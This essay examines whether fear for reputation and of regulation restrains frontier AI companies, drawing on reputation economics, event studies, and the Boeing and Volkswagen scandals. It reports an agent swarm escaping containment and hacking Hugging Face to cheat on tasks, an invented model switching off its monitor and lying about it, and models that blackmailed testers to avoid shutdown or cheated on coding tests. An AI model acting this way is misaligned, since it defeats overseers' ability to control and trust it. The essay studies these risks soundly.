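# Do reputation and the prospect of government action restrain the AI race?

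## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these models can write text, program, operate a computer and do much else, while older AI systems did one job each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies try. Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, put the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI at the top in September 2026. Chinese developers are closing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

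People call the competition among these companies a race because much depends on who gets there first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, lists what a leader stands to gain. It can keep its methods secret, win customers who then find it troublesome to switch, and get scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. The race need not have a finishing line, since companies may simply keep trying to stay ahead of one another. Leading may also help less than it seems to. Askell and colleagues conceded that followers often do better than pioneers, because they can build on the pioneer's research and watch how the market develops. But if leading does help, safety work puts a company at a disadvantage, because it takes time. In a race to the bottom, one company cuts its testing to move faster,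 its rivals expect to fall behind and cut theirs, and they all end up roughly where they were, with more dangerous products. Governments have a stake too. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* describes AI development as national as well as commercial, since countries increasingly see the best systems as vital to their security.

The danger at issue is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for it. A system must have the necessary abilities, such as hiding what it does and working alone for long periods. It must tend to use those abilities against human control. And people must have deployed it with enough access to do harm. People can also lose control more slowly, by a "passive" path, if they hand so many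 decisions to AI that they can no longer oversee them in practice. The European Union's Code of Practice for these models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines loss of control more broadly, requiring only that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Control differs from alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a misaligned system, which does not pursue the goals its developers intend, may still be under control if the safeguards around it hold. The paper reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating grades the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The international report judged in February 2026 that existing systems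 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control.

Both assessments are now out of date. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Martin writes that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), granted that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. The Hugging Face incident belongs near the bottom of that scale, and the question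 is what keeps companies from causing incidents near the top.

### The claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that fear for their reputations and fear of what governments would do restrain AI companies from racing more than anything else does, and restrain them enough. Its proponents argue that a frontier AI company depends on trust. Customers give it their data and their work, sought-after researchers choose it over its rivals, investors pay for profits it has yet to earn, and governments allow it to operate. If one of its models escaped and did serious damage, the company could lose all of this at once, and its losses would grow with the danger. Leaders who look ahead would see this even if they were not good people.

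Several authors make parts of this claim, but none makes all of it. Askell and colleagues gave the fullest account of the mechanism. They argued that unsafe products damage a company's reputation and invite burdensome regulation or lawsuits, so a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should take care. They also thought these incentives looked weaker in AI than in other industries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that recruits, customers and the media push companies to match a rival's safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", but he grants that the race to the bottom is very real. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, focuses more on what the market rewards than on what companies fear. He argues that the pressure to release new models also rewards better tools for aligning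 them, but admits that the trend may not last.

Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear of AI has made it untenable for chief executives to oppose all regulation, so they try to steer it. If Kak is right, public opinion does influence these companies, but it may affect their lobbying more than how they develop AI.

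Others reject the claim outright. In November 2023, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen called restraint a myth in their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*. They said companies had too much money at stake, Congress was too divided to regulate, and rival nations would not hold back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a few unconstrained companies racing for market share and investors' money will produce the worst possible outcomes.

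People on both sides tend to conflate the question of whether reputation and the prospect of government action are the main things holding AI companies back with the question of whether these pressures are strong enough to keep AI under human control. They could be the main restraint and still be too weak. Or the models' limited abilities might be the main restraint today, while fear of governments would be enough to take over once the models became more capable. A list of postponed releases is evidence on the first question, but it is much weaker evidence on whether companies will postpone the next one when they need to.

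Statements by the companies' own leaders count against the claim that existing pressures restrain the race enough. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei called on 30 November for binding law as the only way to make every company comply, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They would have little reason to ask if they thought the existing pressures were enough. But these leaders have a stake in the outcome. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, because large companies can afford the compliance costs and start-ups cannot. Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, which makes it easier for the company to propose that everyone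 slow down.

### What "mainly" means

The descriptive question is whether reputation and the prospect of government action are the main restraint on AI companies. They are if, across many decisions, removing them would change the companies' conduct more than removing any other cause would. In a single decision, a pressure made a difference if the company would have acted differently without it, with everything else unchanged. For example, if a company would have postponed a model even if nobody outside could ever find out why, fear for its reputation did not cause the delay.

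This test can mislead when either of two causes would be enough on its own. A chief executive who thinks a model is dangerous and also fears a congressional hearing would delay its release for either reason. Taking away one reason would not change the decision, so neither seems to matter. In such cases one has to ask what each cause would have done alone.

Pressure from staff is hard to classify. Researchers who threaten to resign over safety act from conviction. But a leader who gives way only to keep them is acting from fear for the company's reputation as an employer, while a leader who comes to agree with them is acting from conviction.

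### Five premises

For the two pressures to restrain a company, five things must be true:

1. Dangerous conduct becomes known.
2. Once known, it costs the company something.
3. The cost exceeds the gain from being first.
4. The company foresees this and changes course in time.
5. Governments act where the market does not.

Much of this fits into one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders learn of the dangerous conduct, *L* the company's loss if they do, and *G* the gain from pressing ahead. A company that cares only about money should hold back when

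*p* × *L* > *G*

and it will do so if its leaders estimate *p* and *L* well enough, and early enough. Suppose that pressing ahead is worth $1 billion and a scandal would cost $15 billion. At a 10% chance of discovery the expected loss is $1.5 billion, and delay pays. At 5% it is $750 million, and the company should go ahead. Governments can change the sum by raising *L* with fines and bans, or by raising *p* with duties to disclose.

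The descriptive claim requires only that a company's leaders believe the loss would be large, since fear of a penalty can hold them back even if the penalty would never have come. The evaluative claim requires more, because the expected loss has to outweigh the gain from racing for every company capable of losing control of its models, including the most reckless.

Each premise is open to doubt, starting with disclosure. Askell and colleagues expected buyers to have little idea how safe a complex AI system is, and warned against relying on accidents to reveal it, since an accident might be irreversible. The company may not know either. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Still, news does get out, as when two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published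 an investigation of the Hugging Face incident within weeks.

Even a public scandal may do little harm to a company's business. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page from If Anyone Builds It by critics of the AI companies, argues that firms which cut corners can stay competitive after massive settlements and damage to their brands. Its example is xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while its chatbot Grok was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. One contract is weak evidence, since nobody knows what xAI would have earned if Grok had behaved better. Externalities, which are harms to people other than the company and its customers, give a more general reason to doubt that reputation restrains companies, because the people harmed have no purchases to withhold.

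The gain from being first is very large. Martin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and that AI stocks fell in the week when their leaders called for a slowdown. He calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution among the large developers, yet Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk.

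Foresight can fail through overconfidence or bad management, and for loss of control the claim depends mostly on whether foresight comes in time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development only after its agents had compromised Hugging Face.

The remaining possible restraint is government action. Askell and colleagues thought AI was unusually hard to regulate because officials would need to understand the technology in detail and companies can move abroad. The accord that the companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. But a threat can work without being carried out, so restraint depends on whether companies expect governments to act.

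### Other explanations of the same restraint

Suppose that a company does hold back. Fear is only one possible reason, and there are four main rivals.

Perhaps nothing terrible has happened so far because models have been too limited to cause it. Amodei thinks proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. If so, the lack of disasters in those years is not evidence that anything was restraining the companies.

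Technical and computing limits can slow a company that wants to go faster. It cannot sell what its engineers have not managed to build, and training and running a model take large amounts of computing power.

The convictions of leaders and staff may also influence what companies do. To examine a worst case, Askell and colleagues modelled companies as caring only about profit, but they did not find this plausible as a description. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

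Finally, legal liability is a company's obligation under existing laws to pay the people it harms. Unlike regulatory threat, it doesn't depend on a government deciding anything new. It is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

An invented case shows how hard these are to tell apart. A company has finished a model it expects to be very profitable. In a late test, the model switches off the software that monitors it, then gives a false account of what it did. The company postpones the release by two months.

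| Explanation | How it accounts for the delay | What would have changed the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear for reputation | Leaders expected customers, staff or investors to leave if the result came out | Certainty that it would stay secret |
| Fear of governments | Leaders expected new rules or sanctions | A government plainly unwilling to act |
| Limited capability | The model was too weak to do serious harm, so the delay made little difference to safety | A more capable model |
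| Technical and computing limits | Engineers could not fix the fault sooner, or lacked the chips to serve customers | A quick repair, or spare chips |
| Convictions | Leaders or staff thought it wrong to release the model | Different people in charge |
| Legal liability | Lawyers expected victims to sue | Immunity from lawsuits |

Outsiders usually see a delay but have to guess at the dispute behind it. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had delayed by six weeks its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue for its mission. A sceptic could answer that a company about to sell shares to the public has unusually strong reasons to avoid a scandal. Either motive could explain the delay. To tell which did, we would need records of what the leaders said before they decided, or a case in which they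 had the same worry and could be sure nobody was watching.

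## How a damaged reputation costs a company money

A scandal costs a company more than its fines only if people had been paying for its good name. Around 1980, economists developed a theory of how this happens, thinking of ordinary goods such as hamburgers and washing machines. It explains where the loss *L* in the arithmetic above comes from and what makes it shrink.

### Paying extra for honesty

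Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed pessimistically that no court enforces promises about quality, managers care only about wealth, and buyers cannot judge a product until they have paid for it. But they also assumed that buyers tell each other everything, which makes reputation much more powerful because a company that cheats one customer loses all of them by the next round of purchases.

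Even this is not enough if competition has pushed the price down to what a good product costs to make. The company then earns no more than it could earn elsewhere, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It makes more by selling a shoddy product once at the price of a good one. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, and nobody makes the good product.

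Customers can give a company a reason not to cheat by paying more than a good product costs to make. The company then earns a surplus on every future sale, which it would lose if it cheated. Klein and Leffler compare this surplus to "protection money". It deters cheating when its present value (what all the future surpluses are worth today) exceeds the one-off gain from cheating.

A surplus attracts new companies. They cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers would take the low price as a sign of cheating. Klein and Leffler argued that they instead spend money on things with little or no resale value, such as advertising, a logo or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, since a company that cheats and loses its customers cannot get the money back. By this standard, AI companies' enormous spending on hardware is weaker collateral than it looks, because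 a disgraced developer could rent its data centres to a rival.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, found that the surplus a company earns from being trusted has to be just large enough to stop it from cutting quality and profiting until buyers notice. In each period, the surplus must at least equal the interest rate times the saving from doing the job badly, a rule Shapiro (1980) had derived in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. If shoddy work would save $10 billion and the interest rate is 10% a year, trust has to earn the company at least $1 billion a year. If it earns less, the company would make more money by taking the $10 billion and leaving the business.

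Shapiro concluded that a legal minimum standard reduces what a company can save by cutting quality to the lowest level allowed, so a smaller surplus is enough to keep it honest. Government action can therefore make reputation more effective, although the two are also rival explanations of good conduct. Shapiro also noted that the standard harms people who would have liked to buy the cheap products it removes.

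### What a race does to the sum

For an AI company, the sum must also include the chance of discovery and the risk that a rival takes the market however well the company behaves. The company then keeps its quality up when

*q* × *π* / (*r* + *h*) ≥ *s*

Here *q* is the chance of being found out (*p* in the earlier arithmetic), *π* is the yearly profit that trust earns, and *s* is the one-off saving from cutting corners. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the company values money next year than money now, and *h* is the yearly chance of losing the market to a rival anyway. *r* and *h* appear in the same place because both make a dollar of future profit worth less today.

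The following figures are illustrative. In every row, trust earns the company $2 billion in the first year, the discount rate is 10%, and cutting corners saves $10 billion.

| Situation | Chance of being found out | Yearly chance of losing the market | Expected loss | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure position | 100% | 0% | $20 billion | Behaves |
| Some competition | 100% | 10% | $10 billion | Could go either way |
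| Race | 100% | 40% | $4 billion | Cuts corners |
| Secure position, poor detection | 25% | 0% | $5 billion | Cuts corners |
| Race, with profit growing 30% a year | 100% | 40% | $10 billion | Could go either way |

In the third row, discovery is certain and the company's leaders are no greedier or more careless than in the first. The only change is that they doubt they will still have the market in a few years, so they have less to lose. A race creates this doubt, which makes reputation a weaker restraint.

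The extreme case is a race with a known finishing date. Klein and Leffler showed that if everyone knows which period will be a company's last, no surplus is large enough. The company will cheat in the last period, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and stop paying extra, which turns the period before into the last one that matters, and so on back to the start. Trust can survive if people know the end will come but not when. An AI company that expects the first developer of some far more capable system to take the whole market, and thinks it can guess the year, is uncomfortably close to the bad case. (Whether companies really do behave this way is a question for models of AI races.)

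But AI companies may have longer horizons than that. Klein and Leffler noted that a company expecting demand to grow needs less of a surplus to stay honest, because most of its profit is still to come. In the last row of the table, growth of 30% a year brings the racing company back to the break-even point. Investors also don't seem to expect the leading companies to lose their markets soon. At a yearly risk of 40%, a company would keep its market for two and a half years on average, and nobody who expected that would have valued OpenAI or Anthropic at the more than $1 trillion that Martin reported in September 2026.

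However, the inequality assumes that *h* is fixed. If cutting corners helps a company stay ahead, it also lowers the company's chance of losing the market. This benefit should be added to the saving *s*, and it could be far larger than the cost of a few months of testing. High valuations make it larger. The prospect of enormous profits therefore gives a company more to lose from a scandal and more to gain from winning, and we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is greater.

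Reputation also restrains a company less when customers have trouble detecting poor quality. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982) gives the example of a safety feature, which buyers struggle to judge even after they have bought it. In Shapiro's model, if customers have only a one in ten chance of noticing the quality they got, the effect is the same as multiplying the discount rate by ten. If quality takes five periods to come to light, the effect is roughly that of a discount rate five times higher. Shapiro concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good work with a lag. A developer that skimps on safety research this year may not see the consequences until it has trained several more generations of models.

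### What share prices show

Economists usually try to measure what a damaged reputation costs a company with an event study. They estimate how the company's shares would normally have moved on the day bad news came out, and call the difference between that and the actual movement the abnormal return. They then subtract fines, compensation and other legal costs from the fall in the company's value, and attribute the rest, the reputational penalty, to reputation. Investors presumably expect customers, lenders and suppliers to offer the company worse terms from then on. Any mistake about the legal costs also makes the estimate of the reputational penalty wrong.

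The largest penalties are for false accounting. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their finances from 1978 to 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of the loss was the share price correcting after false figures had inflated it. Legal penalties made up about 9%, and lost reputation the remaining two thirds. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 came from lost reputation.

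Such a loss should worry any finance director if there is a fair chance of getting caught. Karpoff and colleagues could only guess roughly at that chance. There were 40% as many enforcement actions as companies that corrected their published accounts in the same years. If every correction involved some misconduct, the chance of getting caught would be about 40%, and if half were innocent, it would be about 80%. But many of the companies the authorities caught never corrected their accounts, so the two groups only partly overlap. And a company that lies, escapes the authorities and never corrects its accounts appears in neither count, so the true chance could be much lower.

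Dangerous products are closer to the case of AI. In a 1985 study of car recalls, Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of a recall, and concluded that this was a sufficient deterrent. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) disagreed in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*. From 147 major recalls by American carmakers in four periods between 1967 and 1983, they kept the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in the previous year. Share prices fell, but rebounded about a week later and made up most of the loss.

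When Bromiley and Marcus split the recalls by period and company, the losses were largely confined to Chrysler, which was financially vulnerable, and to 1977 and 1978. In those two years the US road safety agency enforced rules so vigorously that carmakers recalled more cars than they produced. If investors marked companies down mainly when the government was active, part of what looks like a market penalty was a reaction to the threat of regulation.

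Bromiley and Marcus also doubted that managers would notice the penalty, and one they can't see won't deter them, even if it is real on average. An economist can average 91 recalls, but a manager sees only a few, and share prices move for many reasons. They cited an earlier study of alleged corporate crimes in which the shares rose in more than 40% of cases. They also retold the story of a Ford financial officer during the scandal over the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. Ford's shares fell on the day a court acquitted the company and rose after it announced a quarterly loss, and the officer concluded that the stock market was no guide to anything.

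Investors seem able to tell who was at fault. In a 1989 study cited by Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Mitchell and Maloney found that airlines lost value after a crash only if they were to blame for it. Reputation ought to work this way here, since the passengers are the airline's own customers, everybody hears about a crash within hours, and official investigators publish the cause.

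### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Pollution is different, because most of its harm falls on people who don't do business with the polluter. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an early version of the best-known study, gives the example of a metal-plating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their living, but they aren't the company's customers. The customers get the same product as before, so they have no direct reason to leave.

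Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a digest of the same name by the asset manager Mirova. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation. In cases where the penalties were known, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while the average fall in its shares was only 0.62%. A separate calculation, which left out cases that first came to light at settlement, attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

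Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original cases and confirmed the old result. In more recent cases, share prices fell less and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant, even though customers might be expected to care more about the environment now.

Pollution and false accounting differ in many ways besides who gets hurt, so it helps to compare offences within one industry. Armour and colleagues compared companies that British financial regulators punished between 2001 and 2011. The regulators then announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty, so investors learned everything on one day. The researchers excluded cases that had leaked or coincided with other news, which left 40. When a company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable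 products, its shares fell by 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation came to about 0.3% of its value, so nearly all of the fall came from damage to its reputation. When the victims were strangers, as in cases of lax controls on money laundering, the shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%.

There were only 14 of these cases with outside victims, so a modest reputational loss could have gone undetected. The result for customers and investors is also less solid than it looks. Adding back the excluded cases, for a total of 80, halved the fall to 1.32%, and the result passed only one of the paper's two statistical tests. The paper also cites a larger study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than most earlier work. Still, the gap between the two kinds of victim appears in both British finance and American environmental cases, and the theory predicts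 it. The same authors concluded in a VoxEU article that regulators should impose much heavier penalties when the victims are third parties.

Companies' behaviour after a scandal fits the same pattern. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, found that companies caught in serious environmental or social misconduct do more to improve their image, but typically not in ways that benefit the people they harmed. They aim these efforts at consumers, whatever the offence.

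Loss of control could harm a company's customers or outsiders. If an AI agent ignores its instructions and wipes a client's database, the client can take its business elsewhere, and the developer should expect the sort of penalty that follows a fraud or a dangerous product. But OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the catastrophes that people fear most, nearly all of the victims would be strangers to the company responsible, so the comparison with pollution seems closer.

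The comparison isn't exact, because a customer can't judge the quality of the plating from the dumped chemicals, whereas a bank that reads about a developer's agents hacking a stranger has good reason to worry about what they might do inside the bank. Staff may also be unwilling to work for such a company, even if they are in no danger themselves. So an AI company would probably suffer a reputational penalty for harming outsiders. But customers would react to the risk to themselves, so an incident that did a thousand times more damage to the public might not frighten them a thousand times more. As the harm grew, the penalty would fall further short of it.

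### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had about as much reason to protect its reputation as any company in the world. It sold expensive aircraft to a small number of expert buyers, who came back for decades. A crash would be front-page news. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify each new model before airlines could fly it. If reputation and regulation together are enough to make a company careful, they should have made Boeing careful.

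In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's European rival, announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with new engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been thinking about designing an entirely new plane, which would have taken many years. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. It also ordered 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines, a model that Boeing hadn't yet decided to build. Boeing's board approved that model, the 737 MAX, the next month.

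The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the tail. During development, engineers extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

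Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew older 737s would not need expensive simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million a plane if the airline's pilots did need it. A full account of MCAS might have led the FAA to demand such training, and Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual. The company later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

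The FAA was in a weak position to notice. For decades it had lacked the staff to check every part of a new airliner, and it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. It used them because they knew the aircraft far better than government officials did. But Boeing paid their salaries, and the programme was under pressure to keep up with Airbus.

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, an automated flight-control system, which repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought it. Most pilots learned that the system existed only after the crash. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.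 Boeing's shares still closed at a record high on 1 March 2019.

Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA was among the last to act. Boeing lost more than $25 billion in market value in two trading sessions. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Deliveries of all Boeing airliners fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and the board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, that December.

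In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Of that, $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the 346 people killed, though many families also won money from Boeing in separate lawsuits. The airlines could bargain with future orders, but the passengers were not Boeing's customers.

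Boeing survived partly because only Airbus could supply comparable jets in large numbers, and Airbus had a waiting list of several years. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the parent company of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. The US government also had reasons to keep Boeing going, since the company was a major exporter and made many of the country's military aircraft. Being found out cost Boeing a fortune, but the company could not lose all its future profit while customers had no ready alternative.

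This loss was surely many times greater than the saving on training and testing, so a far-sighted company would have designed MCAS differently. But Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a misfiring MCAS within seconds and switch it off, and its managers apparently saw the risk as small. In terms of the inequality, they put the chance of disaster near zero, so the size of the potential loss made little difference to their decision. The threat from Airbus, by contrast, was immediate and easy to measure.

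The damage can also come too late to affect the people who decide how much testing is enough, because a company may exist for a century and their careers are much shorter. Jim McNerney, the chief executive who launched the MAX, stepped down in 2015, more than three years before the Lion Air crash. His successor, Dennis Muilenburg, left with about $60 million in pay and benefits. The penalty did not cure Boeing's safety problems either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it, and the FAA limited Boeing's production until its quality improved.

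### Volkswagen, and whether these cases are typical

Volkswagen deliberately cheated on emissions tests rather than misjudging a risk. The German carmaker wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers struggled to meet the strict limits on nitrogen oxides at an acceptable cost. From the 2009 model year, they installed software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads and US regulators investigated why the results differed from the official tests.

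Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days after its emissions scandal broke, and the scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion. Governments and courts imposed much of that cost through fines, buybacks and settlements. Buyers were more forgiving, and in 2016 Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. The studies of pollution would lead one to expect this, because the people who breathed the fumes had no say in whether others bought the cars. Owners had been deceived, but their cars still drove well.

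However, the Boeing and Volkswagen scandals are famous because such scandals are unusual. Flying became much safer over the decades in which Boeing and Airbus competed, and most carmakers' products do roughly what the makers say. When fear of disgrace persuades an engineer to add another sensor, no accident follows and the decision gets no attention. Judging reputation only by its failures misses these cases.

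This is right, and two scandals can't show that reputation generally fails. The event studies reduce the problem by including every case researchers could find in a given class, though they still omit companies that behaved well and those that got away with misconduct. But reputation alone doesn't explain aviation's good safety record. Governments license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and engineers have had a century to learn from accidents. Frontier AI companies have had only a few years, and they are changing their products much faster than Boeing ever did.

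How reassuring a low failure rate is also depends on how many failures we can tolerate. US authorities charged about 0.32% of listed companies with false accounting in an average year of the sample that Karpoff and colleagues studied. This rate is fairly low, and it leaves out companies that escaped detection. Purely as an illustration, if frontier AI companies lost control of a dangerous model at the same yearly rate, the chance of at least one such failure among five companies over ten years would be about one in seven.

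## Whether the market rewards safer AI companies

Reputation restrains a company best when careless work hurts its own customers and they soon find out. Optimists think many alignment problems are like this. A model that lies to its user or ignores instructions is a bad product, so companies competing for customers should pay to fix it, whatever their leaders think about the long-term dangers.

### The case for optimism

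Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. He doesn't explain why, but presumably it's because customers won't buy an upgrade they don't trust with their work. The faster a company wants to release one, the more it needs ways to find and remove faults quickly.

Rinehart's evidence comes from automated audits. An AI agent called Petri tests a model in long, realistic scenarios meant to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, and a second model scores what happens. Rinehart reports that misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025, with significant progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but he calls xAI "a different story altogether".

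Leike (2026), who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says in *Alignment is not solved* that early in 2025 he was nervous enough about models lying and cheating on programming tests to write an internal memo about it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, did much better in the audits than the company's models from May. Claude Opus 4.5 did better again in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well. Some of the fixes were simple. Many earlier models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic nearly eliminated this kind of behaviour with a few additions to the training.

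A model may behave well in an audit only because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike's team found and removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests. The model then became both less suspicious and better behaved, so Leike thinks recognising tests explains little of the improvement, though he couldn't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

Three rivals made real progress within a year, which benefited customers, but it is less clear that customers caused the progress. Many of Anthropic's researchers joined because they worried about alignment, and they might have done the same work without customers. xAI was under the same pressure to release models and apparently did not improve, which suggests that this pressure alone is not enough.

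Amodei relies more on recruits. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and pressure from all three groups works better if the company setting the example is also the leader.

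This mechanism has an advantage over Rinehart's because researchers can judge safety work that customers never see. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, after complaining publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. But Amodei gives no example of a rival adopting a practice after losing a recruit, and his account makes his own company look good.

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of AI companies copying one another. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025. However, at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish them. Meta published its framework only in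 February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic, and Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) notes that this fulfilled its Seoul promise. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's early adoption supports Amodei's account, but governments were partly responsible for the later frameworks.

Companies can also follow a competitor that weakens its safety commitments. When Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* expressed concern that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. By July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally as danger approached, and that some now made their restraint depend on what competitors did. OpenAI had done this before Anthropic's change, allowing itself in April 2025 to relax its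 safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them.

### The least careful company

Even if the race to the top works as Amodei describes, the least safe company may not improve. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in April 2025 against relying on the race. He accepts that competition creates pressure to be safer, but says this doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely, and he wants minimum safety practices for every frontier developer. Gleave (2025) put the point more strongly in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, saying that we are only as safe as the least safe model.

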